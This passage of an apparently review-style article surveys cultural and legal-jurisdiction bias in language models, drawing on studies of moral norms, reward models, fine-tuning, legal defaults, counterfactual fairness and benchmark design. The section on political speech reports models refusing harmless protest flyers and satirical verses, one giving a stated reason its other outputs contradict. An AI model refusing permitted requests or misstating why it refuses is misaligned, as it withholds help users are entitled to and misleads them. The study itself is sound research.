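*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) reports that English made up about 93% of GPT-3's training text, and that GPT-3's moral scores matched survey answers better in rich Western countries than elsewhere. Unequal amounts of text would produce this pattern, but so would similar moral views among the Western countries. Average moral ratings in Europe and North America correlate at 0.94, so a model that has learned American views will also match many European ones, even if little of its training text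 is about Europe.

GPT-3 also overestimated how acceptable people in countries outside the rich West find acts such as political violence and a man beating his wife. Ramezani and Xu suggest that English text may associate such acts with these countries, which would be an effect of framing, or that it may describe other countries from an English speaker's point of view. They did not sort the text by framing or by author, so they cannot distinguish these explanations from each other or from a simple lack of text.

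Adding accurate information to the training text may not be enough. GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from the Pew survey's website, which suggests that it had seen the survey in training, but it still ranked the countries differently from the survey.

Farid and colleagues tried to trace judgements to particular training documents. They used OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, and OLMoTrace, which finds phrases from an answer in that data. For 75 moral scenarios, the matches came from psychology blogs, education sites, legal and policy pages, encyclopaedias and privacy policies. The model's reasoning was usually only slightly similar in meaning to the matched passages, with scores mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 would mean that their embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers conclude that the model abstracts from its sources instead of copying them.

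Low similarity could equally mean that the passages had little to do with the verdict. The privacy policies support this interpretation, since a shared stock phrase is enough for a match. The researchers also argue that moral dilemmas in the training data shape the model's orientation, but they describe these dilemmas inconsistently, as about 12% of the matched content in the main text and as dominant in a figure caption.

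To show that a body of text caused a model's verdict, researchers would have to remove or rewrite that text, retrain the model and repeat the question. Neither these two studies nor any of the language studies did this, so their evidence on the amount of text, its framing and the role of outsiders' descriptions is correlational.

### The separate roles of pretraining and post-training

Reward models provide better evidence that a lean can begin in pretraining and survive later training. They score a language model's answers during post-training in place of human raters. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model and train it on people's choices between answers.

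Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any post-training. The difference also persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data.

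The mathematics of post-training helps explain why a base model's lean can last. In the idealised form that Christian and colleagues set out, the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* after training is

*p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*y* | *x*) = *p*_base(*y* | *x*) × exp(*β* · *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*.

Here *r* is the reward, *β* sets how much the reward counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers *a* and *b* to the same prompt, *Z* cancels out:

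*p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*a*) / *p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*b*) = [*p*_base(*a*) / *p*_base(*b*)] × exp(*β* · [*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]).

If "freedom" is twice as likely as "love" in the base model and both words receive the same reward, "freedom" stays twice as likely. To make them equally likely, the reward for "love" must be high enough for the exponential term to equal one half. In this idealised case, feedback adjusts the base model's lean without erasing it. The reward model can add to the lean because its scores carry the preferences of the model developers built it from.

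The experiment measured preferences between words, not verdicts about conduct or the values of particular countries. Llama and Gemma also differ in ways other than their pretraining text. For example, Google trained the smaller Gemma models partly to imitate a larger one. The results show that the choice of base model matters, but they don't show which feature of pretraining is responsible.

Post-training can also change moral judgements while pretraining stays the same. Borah and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on conflicts between a local custom and a personal preference. Tuning made Llama much more likely, and Qwen slightly more likely, to allow the personal preference, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the custom. Bhatia and colleagues found that two fine-tuning datasets moved the same model to different positions on immigration,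 which also suggests that the effect depends on the data.

To compare the influence of pretraining and post-training, researchers could take two base models pretrained on different text and train each separately on the same two instruction sets. If the verdicts then grouped by base model more than by instruction set, pretraining would be the stronger influence; the opposite pattern would point to post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses the open models OLMo-7B and T5-11B to separate the effects of the two stages, but it studies cognitive biases, not moral judgements.

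None of these experiments changed who the raters were, so they did not test the plausible claim that a narrow group of raters causes cultural bias. PRISM, a collection of preferences from a diverse group of people, could provide data for a test, although Rystrøm and colleagues note that it is mostly in English. However, diverse raters might not restore diverse answers. The readers in Wu and Piper's survey came from 14 language backgrounds and still preferred GPT-4o's more uniform morals, so rewarding their choices could make a model's answers more uniform.

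### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning lets researchers change the training data without pretraining a model again. In an early experiment, Ramezani and Xu fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]", using individual answers from the World Values Survey. They then measured the correlation between the model's scores and the survey's on held-out data. They also compared the model's scores with the moral ratings of 234 English speakers, and found a correlation of 0.80 before fine-tuning.

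| Held back from training | Survey correlation before | Survey correlation after | English speakers' ratings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of country and topic | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 11 countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 4 topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The experiment shows that adding text about moral views can change a model's estimates of those views, but not that a lack of such text caused the original errors.

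The result for unseen countries is less impressive than it looks, because the model had seen every topic in training and the correlation, like Mohammadi and colleagues', pools topics and countries. Unseen topics are a harder test, and the gain there was much smaller. The fine-tuned model also remained more accurate about Western countries than about others.

Ramezani and Xu interpret the drop on English speakers' ratings as a trade-off between cultures, but fine-tuning can also make a model forget things in general. Fine-tuning a copy of GPT-2 on unrelated text would show how much of the drop had to do with culture.

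In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested fine-tuning on the groups that a model represented worst. The models were Gemma from the United States, Bielik from Poland and Qwen from China. Each model answered a World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. It answered 100 times for each of 63 personas, which combined a country (China, Slovakia or the United States) with a sex, age group and level of education. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was missing from the wave of the survey they used.

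The researchers compared the whole spread of answers, not just the average. If *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at *k* or below, their measure is

*W* = (1/9) × [|*F*ₚₑₒₚₗₑ(1) − *F*ₘₒdₑₗ(1)| + … + |*F*ₚₑₒₚₗₑ(9) − *F*ₘₒdₑₗ(9)|].

A value of 0 means the two spreads are identical. A value of 1 means all the people chose one end of the scale and the model always chose the other.

No model was closest to the population of its own country or to the population used as a stand-in. Qwen did worst on Chinese personas, with an average distance of 0.436. More than half of the Chinese respondents chose 1, but Qwen usually answered 7 or 8. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that raters had rewarded moderately religious answers because they seemed safer, but this is a guess, since they did not test a base version of Qwen or examine its feedback data.

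They then fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen on the five personas each model represented worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. The training data was about 1,000 to 1,200 questions on subjects other than religion, each paired with the most common answer among people who fitted the persona. The table shows the average change in distance on the question about God, where a minus sign means an improvement.

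| Personas | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five targets | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Fine-tuning improved Bielik's results for all five target personas, but its five worst personas were then all Chinese and aged 50 or over. The distance for Chinese men over 65 with little education rose by 251%. Across the 58 non-target personas, the average change was small and not statistically significant, because gains for Slovaks partly offset losses for Chinese people. Including the targets, Bielik's average distance rose by about 0.013, so fine-tuning did not reduce the overall error.

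Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute Bielik's improvement to cultural patterns that carried over from other subjects to religion. But they also describe a general shift towards higher numbers, which is a simpler explanation. Higher answers are more accurate for Americans and Slovaks, many of whom say that God is important to them, and less accurate for most Chinese respondents. If Bielik had learned something specific about Americans, the other American personas should have improved too, but six improved and six got worse.

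Qwen's results strengthen this doubt. On this question, its answers for an older Chinese persona also moved up the scale, although it was trained on Chinese answers and the other model on American ones. The models' differences in size and earlier training may explain part of this. Fine-tuning each model on both countries' answers, and on a version with the answers shuffled between questions, would help show how much of the change depended on whose views were in the data.

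## Audits of legal answers: which country's law is assumed, and how the parties are treated

It is often clear which country's law a legal answer is based on, because the answer refers to particular agencies, statutes and courts. An answer about the Internal Revenue Service describes American tax law, whatever country the user had in mind. Some researchers leave the country out of a question and record which country's law the model applies. Others keep the law fixed and change one detail about a party, such as gender, to see whether the outcome changes.

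### Questions that name no country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher produced matching English and Chinese versions. They tested seven models, four from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Llama model) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat and two small Qwen models).

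Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions, giving 2,520 answers. The conditions differed in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. One had no system prompt, one used an instruction to be helpful and concise, and one used an instruction to give only a single best answer.

A bilingual annotator then read every answer, without knowing which model had produced it, and recorded which country's law or institutions the answer mainly described. The table pools the results from the seven models.

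| System prompt | Language of prompt | US law | Chinese law | Another jurisdiction's law | Several jurisdictions | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
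| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

The single-answer instruction roughly tripled the share of English answers that assumed American law, but it hardly changed the share of Chinese answers that assumed Chinese law. The figure of 74.5% therefore describes models that were told to give a single answer. Without that instruction, models assumed Chinese law in Chinese answers about twice as often as they assumed American law in English answers.

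Which country's law a model assumed depended more on the language of the prompt than on the developer's home country. Across the three conditions, the American models assumed American law in fewer than 1% of their answers in Chinese, and the Chinese models assumed Chinese law in about 3% of their answers in English. Under the single-answer instruction, the Chinese models assumed American law in 81% of their answers in English, compared with 70% for the American models.

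All seven models leaned in the same direction in every condition, but how far they leaned is uncertain. For American models given the "helpful" prompt, switching from English to Chinese raised the share of answers that assumed Chinese law by 45 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 71).

A model that guesses which country's law applies from the language of the question may guess correctly. Most people who write in simplified Chinese characters live in mainland China, so assuming Chinese law will usually be right for them, but not for a Chinese speaker who has lost a job in Germany. Assuming American law is a worse guess for English, since most English speakers live outside the United States. The audit could not count how many people would have received the wrong law, because its prompts did not come from real users. If a retrieval system relied on the same guess, it would also fetch the wrong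 country's statute whenever the guess was wrong.

The Chinese prompts contain clues to the jurisdiction that the English ones lack. They use simplified characters, whereas Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. One prompt contains the term *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), which appears in the title of a mainland Chinese statute. Wang and Suresh could not separate the effect of translated wording from other possible causes.

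They also relied on one main annotator. A second person relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them. This much disagreement could change the percentages somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points between the languages in the use of Chinese law. The prompts are a more serious limit because they only name a topic, while people seeking help usually describe their situation and can answer follow-up questions.

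*WildSEEK* offers a partial check because its English questions come from real chatbot conversations. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model, with another AI model grading the answers. About 9% of answers defaulted to an American perspective without good reason, and 13% did so with web search on. These rates cover questions on every subject, including many whose answers do not depend on the country, so they do not measure how often legal answers make this mistake.

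### Local rules in twelve languages

Many languages are spoken in several countries, so the language of a question may not show which country's answer applies. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tests which country's answer models give in such cases. Its test, LocQA, has 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "When does the fiscal year start?" Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the answers for 49 regions, for a total of 2,156 items. A country counts as a separate region for each of its languages in the test, so Switzerland appears under both French and German.

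The researchers tested 32 models and measured how far each one leaned towards American answers in the 11 languages other than English:

*B*_US = observed share of responses containing the American answer − expected share.

They subtract an expected share because countries often have the same rule. If 5 of the 20 Spanish-speaking countries in the test share the American answer to a question, the expected share for that question in Spanish is 0.25. A score of 0 means the American answer appears no more often than expected. On average, it appeared in 50% of responses against an expected 26%, a bias of 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

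A response counts as containing the American answer even if it also gives the correct local one. For example, a Korean reply that listed the telephone codes of South Korea, the United States and Japan raised the score. The American answer appeared alongside the correct local one in 17.5% of responses and replaced it in 6.5%. In another 8.7%, the model chose an answer that was right for the United States and some countries that share the language but wrong for others, such as the emergency number 911, which is right for Mexico but not for Spain.

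Mor-Lan and colleagues counted any comparison that included the American answer, so their average of 0.24 overstates how often users would receive only the wrong country's rule. Wang and Suresh recommend a brief comparison of several jurisdictions when a model has to answer before it knows the country, and such a comparison could raise the model's LocQA score. They put comparisons in a separate category, which helps explain why they found so few American answers to Chinese prompts.

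A second formula measures which countries a model favours within one language:

*B*_R(*c*) = observed share of matches for country *c* / expected share of matches for country *c*.

A value above 1 means that a country's answers appear more often than expected. In Spanish, the models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Bolivia, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa were under-represented in English.

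Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute this pattern to population. A country's score rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in its number of speakers, which explained 41% of the variation. The Democratic Republic of Congo scored low despite having one of the world's largest French-speaking populations, so the amount of text from and about each country might be a better predictor.

LocQA provides less evidence about law than its size suggests. Its "Law" category has only three questions, on jaywalking, paid holidays and pepper spray. Several other legal rules, including the drinking age and parental leave, are in the "State and Country" category. American bias was 0.05 for the "Law" questions, compared with 0.30 for "State and Country", but the expected share of American answers on the three "Law" questions was 54%, which limited how large the measured bias could be.

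The researchers also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They gave both the same three neutral examples, such as "What is 2+2?", so that the base models would answer in the right format. Instruction tuning increased American bias in every model family and tended to reduce the imbalance between countries that share a language. Each pair of models had the same pretraining, so post-training probably caused these changes.

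Tuned models also gave more answers per question. The larger this increase, the larger the rise in American bias (correlation 0.95). Post-training may therefore have taught the models to list several countries, usually including the United States, rather than to treat American rules as correct everywhere.

In another experiment, the prompts named the country. Among models that answered more than 70% of these questions correctly, the more accurate ones made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were the American answer. A test that always names the country can still miss a model's tendency to assume the wrong country's law, because the model never has to choose a country.

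### The same tasks on five countries' court decisions

A model could assume the right country's law and still understand that country's legal documents poorly. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) tested nine models on original court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The tasks included identifying the type of court, the form of the decision and the subject of the case, though not every task was available for every country. The correct answers came from the records that court registries keep with each decision. A companion benchmark covers Ukraine.

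Many of the high scores did not require legal understanding, because the answer was in the text. A decision of France's highest ordinary court, for instance, opens with the court's name. Ovcharov's simple keyword search, which used no language model, correctly identified the form of 96% of the Dutch documents. Always choosing the more common form would have been correct for 50%.

He then replaced the revealing words with a blank marker and asked the models again. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on the Dutch task, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 0.1 points. One model could therefore score high by matching words and another by reading the document more broadly.

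The models were much less accurate at predicting the outcome of French cases from the facts. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, was right in 44% of cases, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common outcome. The five-country comparison had no Dutch version of this task, so the result does not show that models are worse at French law than at Dutch law. Most of the French cases also came from the highest court, which reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not decide the facts again.

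In an earlier release, the scoring software created a false difference between countries by marking some correct Czech answers as wrong because they contained accents. Seven models' reported accuracy on the form of Czech decisions ranged from 0.3% to 74.8%, when the correct range was 69.8% to 93.1%. Ovcharov withdrew the claim that models could not understand the Czech categories without examples.

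The tasks, courts and answer categories differ too much across the five legal systems for the benchmark to reliably rank models' knowledge of them. The benchmark also doesn't test which country's law a model assumes by default, because the documents show where they come from.

### Requests to criticise political leaders

A country's law might also affect what a model will write for users in other countries. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of this on ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is an independent body that rules on what Meta should allow on its social networks.

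The researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. They sent every request in English from an Australian IP address.

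The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Refusal rates also differed widely between models. GPT-5.2 refused about as often for permissive places (23%) as for restrictive ones (24%), and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% of requests for permissive places and 30% for restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, in one case on the grounds that it could not make one about him "or any other political leader", but it produced all five flyers against Donald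 Trump.

The Oversight Board concludes that models extend restrictions on speech to places where they do not apply. Its example is protesters in Brisbane who want a flyer about events in China. But its flyer prompt began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned and did not include the Australian internet address, so a model could reasonably have inferred that someone would hand out the flyer in Beijing or Bangkok. Refusing to help with a flyer that could put someone in a Thai prison is different from applying Thai law to a person in Australia.

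Some of the results fit this explanation. The models generally refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. When the researchers asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest, some answers advised against it. Among these, the stated reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of answers about restrictive places and 12% of those about permissive ones. However, the Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain why it gave an answer. A better test would repeat the request and state that both the user and the protest are in Brisbane.

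Speech laws alone do not predict the refusals well. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Turkey enforces its speech restrictions, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer requested about President Erdoğan. The models may be reacting to how politically sensitive a subject is, which often but not always goes together with restrictive laws.

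Government influence on the training text is another possible cause. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026 that found American models vulnerable to such influence in languages other than English. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, its English answer was that China is not generally considered one, while its Chinese answer was that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. Government influence could explain the Oversight Board's results only if it also affected answers in English, because the Board used only English prompts.

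Developers may also have trained their models to avoid certain political subjects. But a single company-wide policy would not explain Google's results, because Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers and limericks, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive places. The Board could not separate the effects of training text, later training and deliberate restrictions.

### Changing one detail about a party

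When a user requests a protest flyer, the country can reasonably affect the answer because it changes the danger to the protester. Matched-case tests avoid this problem by changing only a detail that should not affect the outcome, such as a party's gender, name or dialect. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the underlying standard, counterfactual fairness, under which a model should give the same output for two inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute.

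Software can produce such pairs from a template. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) uses a template that gives a criminal defendant's age, race, previous offences and current charge. The code changes only the race, from "White" to "Non-White". Researchers often run each version many times and compare the averages.

Hofmann and colleagues used the same idea in an early study of dialect, published in *Nature* in 2024. They gave models statements in African American English and in Standard American English. The models were more likely to convict hypothetical defendants who used African American English, and to sentence them to death, although the prompts did not mention race. Those models are now several generations old.

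Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested how four models would divide children's time between divorcing parents under Czech law. The story called the parents either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2. The researchers gave one parent a problem, such as depression or heavy drinking, then gave it to the other parent instead. With nine problems and 20 repetitions of each combination, each model received 720 prompts.

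The table shows some of the results for GPT-5 nano. Each figure is the average share of the children's time that the model gave to the parent with the problem.

| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 (Adam's role) | Parent2 (Eve's role) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 47.5% | 48.8% | 47.9% | 44.7% |
| Heavy drinking | 28.2% | 32.4% | 19.4% | 28.4% |
| Violence towards the children | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
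| Violence towards the other parent | 1.9% | 22.2% | 14.7% | 5.3% |

Comparing Adam directly with Eve would be misleading, because their circumstances differ. In the story, the parent in Eve's role took parental leave and earns less. The neutral version helps to separate the effect of the names from the effect of these circumstances:

effect of the names = (Adam − Eve) − (Parent1 − Parent2).

For violence towards the other parent, this gives (1.9 − 22.2) − (14.7 − 5.3), or about −30 percentage points. The names made the outcome much worse for the father relative to the mother. For heavy drinking, the result is (28.2 − 32.4) − (19.4 − 28.4), or about +5. Adam still received less time than Eve, but the gap was smaller than in the version without names. Without that version for comparison, both results would have looked like bias against the father.

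These figures are only suggestive. Each average is based on at most 20 answers, and the answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 points when Eve was violent towards Adam. The software also failed to extract a usable answer from 11% of GPT-5 nano's responses and 20% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Harašta and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and report gender-dependent patterns in only some of the models.

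The neutral version may not be fully neutral either, because a model could infer that the parent who took parental leave is the mother, or that a violent partner is a man. The story always introduced Adam or Parent1 first, which could also affect the answer.

Whether a gap counts as bias depends on what the user asked for. Czech law treats mothers and fathers alike, but in 2024 courts gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5% of cases, down from 86.6% in 2012. A model that predicted more time for mothers might therefore describe the courts accurately, but recommending more time for mothers because of their gender would depart from the law. Harašta and colleagues told the models to apply Czech law, so the law's gender-neutral rule is the relevant standard for their test.

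*LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of models in the role of judge, makes a related distinction between bias and unequal accuracy. Suppose a man and a woman commit the same offence in the same circumstances, and a court sentences each to 12 months. A model that gives the man 14 months and the woman 10 is biased, but it is equally inaccurate about both, since each sentence is off by two months. If the court had given 14 and 10 months, the model would match the court exactly and still be biased. Agreement with past judgments therefore does not show that a model treats the parties equally. The study asks the model about each version of a case in a separate query, so that the model cannot compare them and even out its answers.

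Wu (2026) ran a larger simulation in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, using 20 models as jurors in controversial American criminal cases. Wu kept the facts of each case the same and varied the defendant's background, the defendant's statement to the court, and the juror's political outlook. The models made about 432,000 decisions. Emotional appeals could harm the defendant, because the simulated jurors might treat them as evidence of guilt or inconsistency. The juror's political outlook also strongly affected how severe the verdict was.

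The prompts assigned the juror's political outlook, so the result about outlook reveals little about the models' own defaults. It shows that a user or developer could make the same model harsher or more lenient by describing a different juror. A defendant's statement can be relevant to the verdict, so changing the verdict because of it is not bias in the way that changing it because of gender would be.

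Human judges can be biased too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured members of their own ethnic group, and in which the perceived trustworthiness of a defendant's face helped predict whether the sentence was death or life imprisonment. To test whether a model would make a court's decisions more or less fair, researchers would have to give the same matched cases to the model, to judges working alone, and to judges advised by the model.

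## Why a curated test set can miss these biases

Developers often check a model with a curated test set, a fixed collection of questions with agreed answers that its makers have selected and cleaned. Such tests are easy to repeat and useful for comparing models. But a model can score well on one and still apply American law to a German's question, or judge behaviour in one society by the manners of another. The test can miss these biases because of who labelled the answers, which questions the makers kept, how they worded them, and how they score the replies.

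### Labellers who share the model's assumptions

A model's score on a moral test measures how often it agrees with the people who labelled the answers. Suppose a model treats it as obvious that an adult daughter may move abroad without consulting her parents. If every labeller takes the same view, the model gets full marks, and the result doesn't show that people elsewhere would disagree.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the large collection of moral scenarios that Farid and colleagues later translated. Its labellers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. For the part on well-being, they ranked events by how pleasant a typical American would find them. Later tests relied on similar groups. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), 90% of the annotators lived in the United States and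 the rest in other English-speaking countries. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) recruited only Americans, to ensure that participants had good English. Even *CIVICS* (2024), a dataset of culturally informed values, had only five annotators, all White and living in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU.

A narrow group isn't always a problem. The annotators for *VAL-Bench* (2025) also lived in the United States, but they judged whether two answers took the same position. Nationality should affect that judgement less than it affects a judgement of whether the position is right. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models only with people born and living in the United States, to avoid mixing cultures. That makes the comparison cleaner but limits the result to Americans.

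A test's result can depend heavily on who labels the data. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five Americans and five mainland Chinese to rate 626 computer-generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, for example, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable. Raters within each group agreed well, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. A model that closely matched one group would therefore match the other badly. The researchers chose many of the images to divide the groups, so the figure doesn't describe American and Chinese taste in general. They propose reporting a model's agreement with each group separately.

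### Cleaning that removes disputed cases

Test makers usually delete questions on which labellers disagree, because a disputed label makes a poor answer key. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios with low agreement and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This makes sense for testing whether a model grasps basic moral concepts, but disputed cases often reveal the most about bias. When Dickerson and colleagues compared models' and people's choices about kidney patients, the two differed most where people disagreed with each other.

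The cleaning also limits what a later check on ETHICS can show. Indian annotators agreed with 93.9% of the labels, but they saw only scenarios that had already passed the cleaning. Their agreement suggests that most of the remaining labels hold in India too, but it gives no information about the deleted scenarios.

Recruiting more varied labellers doesn't help a test reveal cultural differences if its makers still delete items with low agreement. Suppose ten Americans all call an act acceptable and ten Indians all call it wrong. If the makers ask only the Americans, they keep the item with a label that the Indians reject, and the test doesn't show the disagreement. If they ask both groups, agreement falls to 50% and they delete the item.

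*MuBench* (2025), a test of models in 61 languages, used GPT-4o to flag culturally sensitive questions and then removed them. GPT-4o flagged far more questions than human experts did, often because they involved religion or regional knowledge. Removing them made the comparison between languages fairer, because the test's questions came from English datasets full of American assumptions. But the scores don't measure how a model handles the kind of question that was removed.

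A better test would keep the disputed items in a separate part and record each labeller's answer and population. A model could then pass by giving the answer that fits the population named in the prompt, or by describing the disagreement when the prompt names none. Lee and colleagues kept both the 266 images that the two groups rated similarly high or similarly low and the 360 that were contested. Errors on the agreed images suggest a general weakness, while errors that favour one group on the contested images suggest a cultural bias.

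### Questions that name the country

Test makers want each question to have one correct answer, so they include every fact the answer depends on. "How much notice must an employer give in Germany?" tests whether a model knows German law. A worker in Berlin may well leave out "in Germany", and only that version shows which country's law the model assumes by default. Wang and Suresh found strong defaults by leaving the country out, as did the LocQA study. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) cites a study in which prompts that named no culture similarly produced text closest to Western regions.

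Existing legal tests also typically treat the relevant law as already identified and still in force, according to a review in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026).

Test makers could ask each question twice, once with the country and once without. If a model gives the right German rule when the prompt names Germany but an American rule when it doesn't, the problem is the country it assumes by default, not a lack of legal knowledge. The version without the country needs different scoring, because an answer key with one right option would give no credit for the replies that Wang and Suresh recommend, such as asking which country the user means.

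### AI graders with the same blind spots

Free-text answers take people a long time to mark, so developers often have another model grade them. If the grader was trained on similar text, it may accept the same mistakes. *JuICE* (2026), a test of such graders, gives the example of a story set in Bangladesh whose character sits in a coffee shop, although a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. A grader that also associates city life with coffee shops would not flag this as a mistake.

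In *JuICE*, 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 model-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice. Ten AI graders then looked for errors in the same texts. The researchers scored the graders with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that the grader reports). A perfect score is 1, and the best grader scored 0.51. No grader found more than 48% of the errors that the native speakers had marked. Recall was lowest for errors where a text left out essential cultural context. The six best graders found only 19% to 31% of these.

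A grader can also work well for one community and badly for another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities rated AI-generated stories, and five AI graders rated the same stories. The graders' ratings correlated with the community's at 0.8 to 0.9 for the Luo but only about 0.3 to 0.4 for the AmaXhosa. Agreement among people within each community was similar, so noisier human ratings are unlikely to explain the gap.

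Models sometimes lean towards non-Western judgements. Lee and colleagues had six models rate their images on a five-point scale. For Chinese images, the models' ratings differed by an average of 0.94 points from the Chinese group's and 1.83 points from the American group's. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so their ratings were closer to those of whichever group was more lenient, which for these images was the Chinese group. Telling the models to answer as an American reduced the lean but usually didn't remove it.

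*CURE* (2025) reports better results. Its AI grader's scores for 400 answers to cultural questions correlated at 0.72 to 0.81 with human ratings. But those ratings came from three trained annotators who used the same rubric, so the correlations show that the grader can apply a rubric much as they do, which is easier than judging as members of each culture would. Of the 78 answers on which the grader and annotators disagreed strongly, 38% involved distinctions between subgroups and 32% involved ambiguous conflicts between norms.

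Better instructions help only a little. When *JuICE* gave a Gemma grader definitions and examples of each type of error, its recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39 but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so F1 hardly changed. Developers therefore need to compare a grader's judgements with those of members of each population before relying on it for that population, and to keep human graders where the two disagree.

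### What an average score conceals

Even with good labels, a test can miss a weakness if few of its questions test for it. *Global MMLU* (2024) examined MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Of the questions that required cultural knowledge, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and 73.9% of those Western questions required knowledge of the United States.

Suppose that 90% of a test's items are Western, and that a model scores 90% on these and 60% on the rest. Its average is

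0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%.

The average can rise while the gap grows. If the next version of the model scores 92% on the Western items and 50% on the non-Western items, its average is 87.8%. Separate scores for each group would reveal this, but only if each group has enough items. A 100-item test with this mix has ten non-Western items, and the 95% interval for a score of 6 out of 10 runs from about 31% to 83%.

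Averages over people have a similar weakness. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The models then answered held-out questions as personas with a given country, age, sex, education and so on. For a question with *k* ordered options, the researchers defined the similarity of two answers *a* and *b* as

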